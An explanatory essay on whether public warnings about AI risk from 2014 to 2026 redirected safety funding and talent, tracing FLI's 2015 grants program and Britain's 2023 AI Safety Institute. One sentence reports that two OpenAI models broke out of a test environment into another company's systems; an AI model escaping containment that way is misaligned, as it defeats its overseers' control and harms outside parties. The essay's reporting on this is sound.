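# Did Public Warnings About AI Change Where Safety Money and Talent Went?

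## The warnings, and what it would mean for them to have worked

AI safety research is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some of it is technical research on how trained models come to behave as they do and how people can keep them under control. The rest is governance, which includes policy, law, institutions and advocacy. People who count the field's money, staff or papers define the field differently, so their totals for the same year can differ widely even if they all count honestly.

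Since 2014, well-known scientists, entrepreneurs and eventually the heads of leading AI companies have publicly warned that advanced AI could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. Their statements cluster in three waves, in 2014–2015, 2023 and 2025–2026. Safety research grew over the same years. The warnings may have caused some of this growth, but several of the people who gave the early ones already advised or funded safety organizations, and AI was improving fast enough to alarm people even without public warnings.

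### The field before 2014

Three organizations made up most of the AI safety field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and studied how to ensure that a machine far more intelligent than people would act as its makers intended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford since 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge dated from 2012 and studied other catastrophic risks as well as AI. The volunteer-run Future of Life Institute (FLI) joined them in 2014.

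In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek named these same four non-profits in an op-ed, *Stephen Hawking*, in The Independent. Outside such groups, they wrote, "little serious research is devoted to these issues." They were not neutral, since Tegmark had co-founded FLI and the University of Cambridge (2014) listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board. Conn (2015), writing for FLI in *2015*, likewise recalled that relatively few AI researchers had thought about safety before FLI's first conference, though FLI, as the host, had an interest in that claim. The profession had already given the subject some attention, as the main American association of AI researchers had convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09.

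Other evidence of the field's size is consistent with the op-ed, though. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists five people from MIRI and five from FHI among its prominent signatories. Ten is a minimum, since the list includes only well-known names, but even several times that number would have been a small field.

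Few donors funded them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also co-founded both CSER and FLI. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), writing as CSER's executive director in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, credited Tallinn with funding the conference that led to the 2015 letter. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford acknowledged the Oxford Martin School, a research school within the university, and the Alexander Tamas Fellowship. In a field with so few backers, a single new donor can shift total funding, and the same person may be a funder, adviser and public advocate.

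### The warnings in order

The first wave of warnings began with the *Independent* op-ed. That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on what might follow if machines came to outthink people, and why their makers might be unable to correct them. On August 3, Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book in a tweet and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes," as Pasick (2014) reported in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. He had read it some weeks before its American release, according to Newcomb (2014) in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. On October 24, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI probably our "biggest existential threat" and said he was inclined to favor national or even international oversight, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*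 (2014). Hawking went further in December. When a BBC interviewer asked about an upgrade to his speech system, he said that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," as reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

FLI held its conference in Puerto Rico from January 2 to 5, 2015, and published the open letter soon afterwards. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) is dated January 11, when just over 70 researchers had signed; the total later passed 11,000. Hawking and Musk signed, as did the three founders of DeepMind (the London AI company that Google had bought) and the machine-learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The letter is mild. It refers to "potential pitfalls" and to making AI "robust and beneficial," and doesn't contain the words "risk" or "extinction." People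 took it as a warning because of who had signed it and what Hawking and Musk had been saying for months.

Eight years later, on March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a second letter on advanced AI, very different in tone from the first. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority." According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI,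 Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed.

The third wave began on October 22, 2025, with another FLI statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human minds, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The first names listed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which Hardin (2026) wrote for FLI, include Hinton, Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser. AI researchers had become a minority of those giving the warning.

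The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026. The blogger thezvi reprinted its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with a count of 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. A tally he quoted put the signatories at nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff and about 3 percent of OpenAI's. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

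In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives." Reports differ on the day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, gives Monday the 7th. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, gives Tuesday the 8th, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, give the 9th. The difference matters only when comparing the post with daily data. Within days, several AI chief executives called for a slowdown.

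Grouping the warnings into waves is a convenience, since warnings continued between them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two senior figures at OpenAI, left in May 2024 amid disputes over safety, and that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril." Comparing the months before and after a famous letter therefore shows only how periods with more warning differ from periods with less.

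### What the signatories asked for

The January 2015 signatories recommended "expanded research," attached a document of research directions, and asked for nothing more. More research requires more researchers and money to pay them, so grant records and headcounts are a fair test of whether the signatories got what they wanted.

If every lab had stopped training for six months in 2023, the letter's signatories would have got what they asked for without any extra money going to safety research. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), so the letter failed on its main demand, whatever it may have done for the field's budget. The prohibition called for in 2025 could also be achieved without new safety funding. For both of these later statements, new money and staff would be a by-product, and their absence would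 not count as failure.

The division has exceptions on both sides. Musk was already talking about regulation in October 2014. The pause letter's long list of things for governments and developers to arrange includes "robust public funding for technical AI safety research," between liability for harms and institutions to cope with economic disruption. The extinction statement has no program; its organizers wanted to "open up discussion," according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Somebody would have to pay researchers to build the tools that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" requested in 2026. That makes it closer to the 2015 letter than to any of the warnings in between, although its signatories were addressing a government rather than, as in 2015, their own profession.

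### How a warning could move money or people

Suppose safety research grows in the year after a famous letter. At least five causal stories would fit.

A warning may work by persuading a donor to give. On January 15, 2015, four days after CSER's notice of the letter, Musk announced $10 million for research grants. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots described the gift as aimed at implementing the letter's call. But Musk had signed the letter himself and had been warning about AI since the previous August, so the donor who responded was also one of the people giving the warning.

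Recruits are harder to see. Coxon addressed researchers at the labs directly and, as Nolan reported, urged them to think about how the coming years would "actually feel." That appeal moved talent into safety only if a particular person read it and took up safety work. Even a wave of resignations would not be enough to show this, because people who quit a lab in protest don't necessarily join safety research. Coxon asked his readers to "call for different conditions," which they could do without leaving their jobs.

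Governments can respond too, and they have more to spend than any donor. According to Lichtenberg, within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Neither statement committed any money, but officials could still fund staff and research, as some did when they set up AI safety institutes after the warnings of 2023.

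In the remaining two stories, the warnings deserve less credit. In the first, a common cause produces both the letter and the growth. GPT-4 is a clear example. The pause letter's signatories named it in their central demand, and a computer science student who switched to safety research that April may have done so after an evening with the model, without ever reading the letter. In July 2026, shortly before "Pacing the Frontier," OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Nolan described widespread alarm inside and outside the labs. A researcher who moved into safety that August could have been responding to the disclosure, to "Pacing the Frontier," or to both. Public opinion can also be a common cause. According to Lichtenberg, some of the response to Coxon came from a backlash against data centers,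 which had turned into majority opposition in February and March 2026. Other people had given much the same warning before then, with much less effect.

Causation could also run in reverse, with existing safety organizations and their funders producing the warnings. For the first wave, the evidence of this is strong, and much of it comes from the organizations themselves. Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) drafted the 2015 letter with Russell and Tegmark. Tallinn paid for the conference. Hawking and Musk were already advisers to CSER when they signed, as CSER mentioned at the time, and the book that Musk recommended in August 2014 was by FHI's director. FHI wrote with pleasure that the letter had won attention for research that it and its funders "have been pushing for so hard." The 2023 extinction statement came from a similar source, the Center for AI Safety, which counts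 building up the field as part of its mission.

The warnings could still have helped, just as an advertisement can bring donations to the charity that bought it. But if Tallinn's money and Bostrom's book were already drawing people in, that earlier effort would have produced both the letter and some of the growth that followed. It would then deserve part of the credit, and the growth would be weaker evidence that the letter made a difference.

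### Counterfactuals and durable capacity

Claiming that a warning worked means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. In an invented example, spending on safety research is $10 million a year when someone publishes a letter, and $30 million a year two years later. If spending would have reached $25 million anyway, the letter caused $5 million of the increase, or a quarter of it. Records show only the actual spending, so every claim about the warnings' effect depends on an estimate of the counterfactual. One way to estimate it is to use a comparison series, a count for a similar field that the warnings did not target, and assume that the two fields would otherwise have grown alike.

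A warning can also bring forward funding that would have come anyway. Musk was advising CSER before the letter existed, and he might have given $10 million to safety research in 2016 or 2017 without it. The letter would then have given the field a head start of a year or two, which is useful to a field of a few dozen people but is not the same as $10 million that would never have come. When counting people, the usual mistake is to include those who have only relabeled their work. If a computer scientist who already worked on software reliability starts calling it AI safety, the headcount rises without any additional work being done.

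Durable capacity means the organizations, posts, training routes and research output that still exist some years after the attention has passed. It is a stricter test than money raised. A commitment is only a promise, which the funder may pay out over several years, and a three-year grant can support a doctoral student who publishes two papers and then leaves the field. Headcounts also mislead if they mix volunteers with salaried staff, so careful counts use full-time equivalents (FTE), in which two half-time people count as one. Long-established organizations can close too, as FHI, one of the three the field started with, did in April 2024.

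The older waves are easier to judge by this test. More than eleven years have passed since the 2015 letter, long enough to see which of its grantees stayed and which institutions lasted. The organizations founded in 2023 are about three years old, and many may still be funded by their first grants. The most anyone can observe so far after the 2026 warnings is promises, job advertisements and attention.

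## The 2015 grants program traced from letter to laboratory

The clearest case of a warning turning into research money is the grants program that FLI ran in 2015. In a January letter, researchers called for work on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and on July 1 FLI announced 37 teams that would share about $7 million to do it. FLI published each recipient's name, institution and award, and a second funder wrote candidly about how the process went. With these records, we can trace the money to particular laboratories and see at which steps the letter made a difference.

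### From the conference to the gift

The Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico had 79 participants, according to the institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). Most were AI researchers or people from industry, joined by some experts in economics, law and ethics. Their aim was to identify research that could make AI more useful and less dangerous. People already working on AI safety were closely involved. CSER helped organize the conference, the Future of Humanity Institute sent much of the research staff of one of its Oxford programs, and Bostrom gave a talk on research into the safety of superintelligence. Conn wrote that essentially everyone had signed the open letter by the end.

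The document attached to the letter had more practical effect than the letter's few paragraphs. It set out research topics the participants had discussed, and FLI built its grants program on it. Russell, Tegmark and Dewey drafted both texts, so they shaped the warning and the terms on which researchers could get money to respond to it.

Musk attended the conference, but accounts differ on when he pledged the $10 million. CSER (2015) reported on January 15 that the pledge followed his participation. According to Conn's review of the year, he announced it "at the end of the conference," which would be about January 5, before FLI published the letter. If Conn is right, the public letter can't have persuaded him, although the draft and the people signing it could have.

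Musk's own explanation suggests that the letter prompted his gift. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, reproduced in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, adding that he agreed with them. FLI repeated this account in July. But the explanation comes from a press statement about a gift to FLI, which had organized the letter, and Musk had already been worried for some time. Fortune (2020) traced his concern, like Tallinn's, to an early investment in DeepMind. The researchers' agreement probably did less to change his mind about the danger than to show him that respected academics would take the money and how they would use it.

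### The call for proposals and the top-up

FLI soon invited researchers to apply for two kinds of grant, one for projects by individuals or small teams and one for new research centers. It set aside $6 million of Musk's money for the first round. Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million. Sixteen reviewers helped FLI choose among them, and about one in eight received a grant.

Open Philanthropy, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, followed the competition closely. It had made AI risk a priority that March and would later become the field's largest philanthropic funder. Howie Lempel, a program officer there, read the first-stage applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave some promising proposals unfunded. Around May they told FLI to expect at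 least $1 million more, and after the review panel met in late June they settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives another reason for the grant: good applicants turned away from the field's first formal call for proposals might lose interest in safety research.

The extra money also made it easier for FLI to meet a condition on Musk's gift. FLI had to spend his $6 million at a rate of $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects drew only on the first year's money, so if FLI funded many of them, it would run out in the first year and have money left over in the third. Open Philanthropy's grant could cover short projects, and Lempel helped applicants spread others over a longer period. He worked on about ten budgets.

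Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 winning projects had fallen below the cutoff before Open Philanthropy stepped in. Even those eight might have received something if FLI had cut other grants. Amodei's seat on the review panel may have mattered as much as the money. He argued for 11 proposals at the first stage, of which ten advanced and four won grants. Open Philanthropy thought those four would probably have dropped out without him.

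The terms of the competition, the first big program in AI safety, may have put off some of the researchers whose work would matter most. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and it capped university overheads at 15 percent. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because the likely awards were too small to justify the work of applying, though they stayed in. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did disappear between the two stages. GiveWell suspected that this was partly why the winners included little on deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems.

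### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the program range from $2.9 million to $11 million, mostly because they measure different things. The largest appears in the headline of the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, and matches Musk's entire pledge plus Open Philanthropy's grant. But FLI was holding back $4 million of Musk's money for later, which left $7,186,000 for the first round, with $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. Kumar (2015) reported this for FLI as "about $7 million" in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, described the whole $7 million as part of Musk's $10 million, which credited him with Open Philanthropy's share as well.

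The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in its annual report that it awarded $7.1 million, but the awards listed there add up to $6,704,830, nearly $400,000 less. The cost of peer review can't explain the difference, since FLI spent at most about $60,000 on it that year. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives an even lower figure, $6.5 million, for the same 37 recipients. Grants that ended early or that recipients turned down could explain that lower figure, but this is a guess. The itemized total is the best figure for what FLI intended to pay.

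FLI spent $2.9 million in total in 2015, and 89 percent of it, about $2.6 million, went to the new grants. Most of these payments were first installments, so counting the program as $10 million of safety research in 2015 would overstate that year's spending nearly fourfold.

### Where the money went

Sorted by their titles and published summaries, the 37 awards divide as follows.

| Subject | Awards | Total | Share of money |
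|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, verification and transparency of AI systems | 9 | $1,560,394 | 23% |
| Human values, ethics and intentions in AI systems | 8 | $1,414,689 | 21% |
| Design and control of advanced AI agents | 6 | $831,800 | 12% |
| Policy, economics, strategy and forecasting | 9 | $949,140 | 14% |
| Research center at Oxford | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |

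The grouping is debatable. Open Philanthropy, for instance, counted only six projects on policy and strategy. But technical research received more than half the money under any reasonable grouping, as CSER had said in January that it would.

The technical projects varied. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to study how an AI system can recognize a situation its designers never anticipated, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to infer people's preferences from their choices, allowing for procrastination and bad planning. Benja Fallenstein at MIRI received $250,000 for mathematical work on aligning superintelligent machines with human interests, including how to design an agent that would not resist its programmers' corrections. Other grants were only loosely connected to the danger of losing control of advanced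 AI. Heather Roff at the University of Denver studied human control of autonomous weapons, and Michael Webb at Stanford studied the economic transition to AI.

The biggest award by far, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge center. He said it would study AI's long-term effects, the strategic implications of systems that surpass people in most fields, and possible policy responses, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The median of all 37 awards was $125,000, spread over up to three years, and 12 were below $100,000. Open Philanthropy found that many of the three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost.

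Even a small grant could matter to a very small organization. AI Impacts, a project on forecasting AI's development that Katja Grace ran at MIRI, received $49,310. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that, with another $8,700 from FHI, the project could afford one part-time researcher until September 2016.

Universities received 29 of the awards and 86 percent of the money. Oxford received the most, $1.85 million, mostly for Bostrom's center, and Stanford came next with five awards worth $770,341. The winning teams worked in six countries on three continents, spread much more widely than the few organizations that made up the field in 2014.

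The two largest project grants went to Russell, with $342,727, and to Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova, with $275,000. Both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board when it announced the program. Both were also eminent in AI, and Open Philanthropy found that the panel had consistently judged proposals on quality, favoring neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety field. Open Philanthropy was close to the applicants too. GiveWell disclosed that one applicant was its paid scientific adviser, that several had links with FHI, where one of its analysts had worked, and that MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell employees. Dewey, who helped draft the letter, also helped run the competition. By 2017 he was Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, and his opinions of the projects appear throughout its review. The main assessment of the program therefore includes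 no outsider's view, though it would have been hard to find anyone both qualified and independent in such a small field.

### How much of it was new

Conn's claim that relatively few AI researchers had thought about safety before the conference is fairly well supported if safety means keeping very capable machines under human control. GiveWell described FLI's call as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, gave a similar history. He said early AI programs worked in settings where everything was known, such as chess, and that from the 1980s researchers learned to handle uncertainty they could describe in advance. The next step was to handle conditions nobody had anticipated, and he expected his grant to start that work. Both sources had reasons to stress novelty, since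 Dietterich had won a grant and GiveWell's partner organization was a funder.

The claim looks weaker if safety includes making software reliable. Dewey explained the program to Vanian by comparing AI researchers to the staff of a nuclear plant, where one engineer improves the reactor's efficiency while another makes sure it doesn't blow up. Computer scientists were already doing the second kind of work. André Platzer's grant at Carnegie Mellon was for "faster verification" of AI-based systems that control physical machinery, which suggests that slower methods already existed. Alex Aiken at Stanford proposed formal proofs that AI software does what its mathematics requires, and Benjamin Rubinstein in Melbourne proposed testing the security of machine-learning systems. Almost 300 applicants produced proposals within a few months, so they probably built on earlier work.

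By 2017, Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that researchers could present a project as AI safety while continuing work they would have done anyway. To the extent that the 37 teams did this, it would be a mistake to count them as newcomers to the field.

The program also gave $2.1 million, or 32 percent of its money, to groups already concerned about AI risk: Bostrom's center, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, and the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program. All were part of, or close to, effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to spend money and time and that had long been interested in AI risk. Open Philanthropy counted eight grants to people and organizations in the movement who would probably have pursued similar projects even without FLI's money.

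But its reviewers also identified nine promising projects that seemed unlikely to have happened without the program, and four more that seemed especially good for the field's growth. They had low confidence in these judgments because they had not examined the projects in depth. Nine of 37 is also a cautious count of what the program added, since it leaves out any new project that was less promising. Even so, it is far below the 37 new safety teams that the announcement might suggest.

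The chain from the conference to the grants is well documented, but it began inside the field, at an event that safety organizations and their backers had arranged. The conference may have been enough to produce the gift and the grants without a public letter.

The letter had a clearer effect at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US government research funder. Hector Munoz-Avila, a program director there, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, as Open Philanthropy understood it. Russell argued that one of the NSF's calls for proposals should include language like that in FLI's call. Someone outside the small circle of safety organizations and their donors therefore seems to have acted on the letter. Open Philanthropy also thought that an explainable AI program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, might be related to the publicity around the grants, but it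 had no specific evidence.

### What became of the grantees

When Open Philanthropy reviewed the program in April 2017, the projects had been running for a year and a half. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees and 87 workshops they had organized or attended. A little over one paper per team is respectable for grants of that size. But academics publish papers whatever they work on, so the total doesn't show how much of the research was new.

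Open Philanthropy looked more closely at the eight projects that had depended on its money. After their first year, six seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It mostly avoided naming projects, to protect the researchers' reputations, so readers can't tell which two fell short or whether their leaders stayed in the field. One success it did name was a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, ran with the program's support at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped build the field. Steinhardt was also one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

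Later funding records show what a few of the others did next:

- Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016). That is 16 times his FLI grant.
- Paul Christiano, who had received $50,000 at Berkeley to study human oversight of AI, was giving out money himself two years later. Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, planned to spend about $120,000 that year on independent researchers.
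- Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford both won grants again in FLI's next round, in 2018, for work on learning human preferences and making capable AI safe.

Bostrom's case is less encouraging for institutions. He received the program's largest award, and FHI closed less than nine years later, though the people who had worked with him could continue their work elsewhere.

These traces cover only five of the 37 recipients and are biased toward successes, because people who win new grants are easier to find than people who drop out. Two of the five, Bostrom and Russell, had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI before the program began. For the other 32, Open Philanthropy's review ends before many of the grants did. A test of whether the program brought people into the field permanently would compare what each recipient published before 2015 with what they published in 2020 and 2025. Five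 careers are too few to estimate a retention rate, but they show some grantees were still working on safety when their first grants ended.

### Later rounds and other donors

FLI's second round, in July 2018, was smaller and narrower, funding work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A total of 181 teams applied for $47 million, and ten received grants totaling $2 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). About one applicant in 18 succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015. Many researchers were still willing to do this kind of work, or at least to apply for money to do it.

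All ten grants went to academics. The two largest, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe at Yale for a program on AI governance and to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University for mathematical research on controlling a universal AI. The grants averaged $200,000, more than the typical project grant in 2015.

Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, explained that both rounds of grants came out of Musk's original $10 million. FLI thanked Musk for the 2018 money, but adding those grants to his pledge would count the same money twice. Together the two rounds used at most $8 million of the pledge, and the lists of awards don't show what happened to the rest.

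Musk gave to FLI again in 2021, when his foundation sent it $4 million, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022). He was still an adviser to FLI at the time. The gift was less than 0.1% of his charitable donations that year, and it may not all have gone to AI, since FLI also works on biotechnology. Musk's interest in AI had long since gone beyond funding safety research at universities, as he had co-founded OpenAI in December 2015.

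FLI found a bigger donor in Vitalik Buterin, best known for creating the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In July 2021 it announced a $25 million grant program to reduce the risk of human extinction. *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) credited the program to Buterin and to supporters of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. Like FLI, the program covered other dangers as well as AI. Part of Buterin's wider gift became an endowment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, so FLI no longer depended on finding a new donor for each round. FLI, which volunteers ran almost entirely in 2015, now has more than 35 full-time staff.

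Buterin made his gift six years after the open letter, outside all three warning waves. The letter and Musk's grants had made FLI known as a funder of AI safety research, which may have helped attract him, but this is weak evidence that the 2015 warnings led to his gift.

Vitalik Buterin's money pays for the kind of long training that the 2015 grants mostly couldn't. The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship supports doctoral students who work on preventing AI from causing an existential catastrophe. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes five years of funding that covers tuition, fees, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, and $10,000 for research costs. FLI was still taking applications in November 2025, almost eleven years after the Puerto Rico conference.

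## What governments did after the 2023 statements

Governments played little part in what followed the 2015 letter, but in 2023 several acted quickly, beginning with Britain. Within eight months of the pause letter of March 22, Britain had set up an expert taskforce, hosted a world summit on AI safety and announced the first state institute for testing advanced AI. The dates only partly support the idea that Britain was responding to the pause letter and the extinction statement of May 30, because ministers had announced the taskforce before either statement and funded it before the second.

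### The taskforce came first

The British government announced the taskforce in its Integrated Review Refresh, a foreign and security policy paper published on March 13, nine days before the pause letter. On April 24 it committed £100 million to the taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and wanted businesses and public services to adopt them. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on public service procurement. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised that the taskforce would put safety and reliability first, mainly so that people would trust the technology enough to use it. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned the pause letter. The letter came too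 late to have prompted the taskforce, though it could have affected the size of the budget.

Political leaders began meeting the heads of AI companies in May 2023. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the guests on May 4. The officials there included Gina Raimondo, whose Commerce Department later housed the US AI Safety Institute, and Susan Rice, who in 2025 signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

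On May 24 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats," and the three executives agreed to work with the taskforce, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* noted that this was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged an existential risk from AI. All three executives signed the extinction statement, which was published six days later.

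The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute's origins to this meeting. Sunak recalled the executives telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating and that the pace was "surprising even to them." He was speaking three years later about an institute he is proud of, so he may remember the events as neater than they were. But his story fits the official account from the day of the meeting, which already described the taskforce as a body that would advance AI safety and inform other countries' approaches.

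### The turn to safety

Sunak immediately retweeted the extinction statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this," according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. To reassure the public, he pointed to his meeting with the executives the week before. On June 5 Matt Clifford, who had been advising him on the taskforce since April, warned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans," according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023).

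On June 7, eight days after the statement, Sunak announced the summit. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentions that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before of the danger AI could pose to humanity. It also lists Sunak's talks with the company heads and with the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies in May. Eight days is little time to plan a world summit and agree on it with allies, so the idea probably predated the statement. The statement could still have helped Sunak present the summit as urgent.

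The clearest change after May was in the taskforce's purpose. On June 18 the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed safety research before the summit as a key focus of his role and omitted the procurement planned in April. On October 26, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute and described the £100 million as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world." Six months earlier, he had introduced the same money as a way to grow the economy.

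A count of safety spending would show a £100 million jump in 2023, but ministers had promised the money before the extinction statement and originally meant much of it for something else. The warnings may have caused the change of purpose. That change had a real effect, because researchers who might have helped ministries buy chatbots tested models for dangerous abilities instead, but it was not the same as adding £100 million of new money.

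The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. On the first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In Seoul the following May, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in an international network. All of this came after both statements, but much of the later growth came from governments copying Britain. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, visited Australian leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own center in 2026. The New York Times lists Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the other countries with similar bodies.

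### The reasons officials gave

Five British documents mark the main decisions of 2023. The table shows which of the likely influences officials mentioned in each.

| Document | Extinction statement | ChatGPT or similar products | Company heads' meetings or warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce funding, April 24 | Not yet published | Yes | No |
| Downing Street meeting, May 24 | Not yet published | No | Yes |
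| Summit announcement, June 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hogarth's appointment, June 18 | No | Yes | No |
| Sunak's speech, October 26 | Yes | No | Yes |

Officials mentioned the extinction statement in two of the three documents that followed it, and never mentioned the pause letter. They had good reason to avoid the letter even if it had influenced them, because it called for a moratorium and they were promising growth. In his October speech, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full, but he also said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate."

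The statement's influence on Sunak is hard to separate from that of the company heads. He argued that leaders had to act because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks." He could have learned that from the signatures or from the executives in person, whom he had met before the statement came out. Without the statement, he would still have had the taskforce, the executives' private warnings and the G7 talks, but no public text signed by hundreds of experts to quote when he asked voters to take a strange-sounding danger seriously. Politicians value that kind of support, but it more likely sped up or strengthened the decisions than caused them.

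### Why people signed the pause letter

No pause followed the March letter, but many of its signatories had never expected one.

For a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed the letter, and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried*. They wrote to 143 people: the first hundred whose email addresses were public and nearly all the early signatories with links to MIT. Thirty-seven replied, and 21 of those gave interviews. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

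The respondents wanted the letter to attract attention. Some hoped it would give developers an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought it gave companies "some cover" and guessed that they had slowed down a little, though he admitted nobody could know. Others were thinking of governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, who studies the ethics of robots. Every respondent thought AI was developing too fast.

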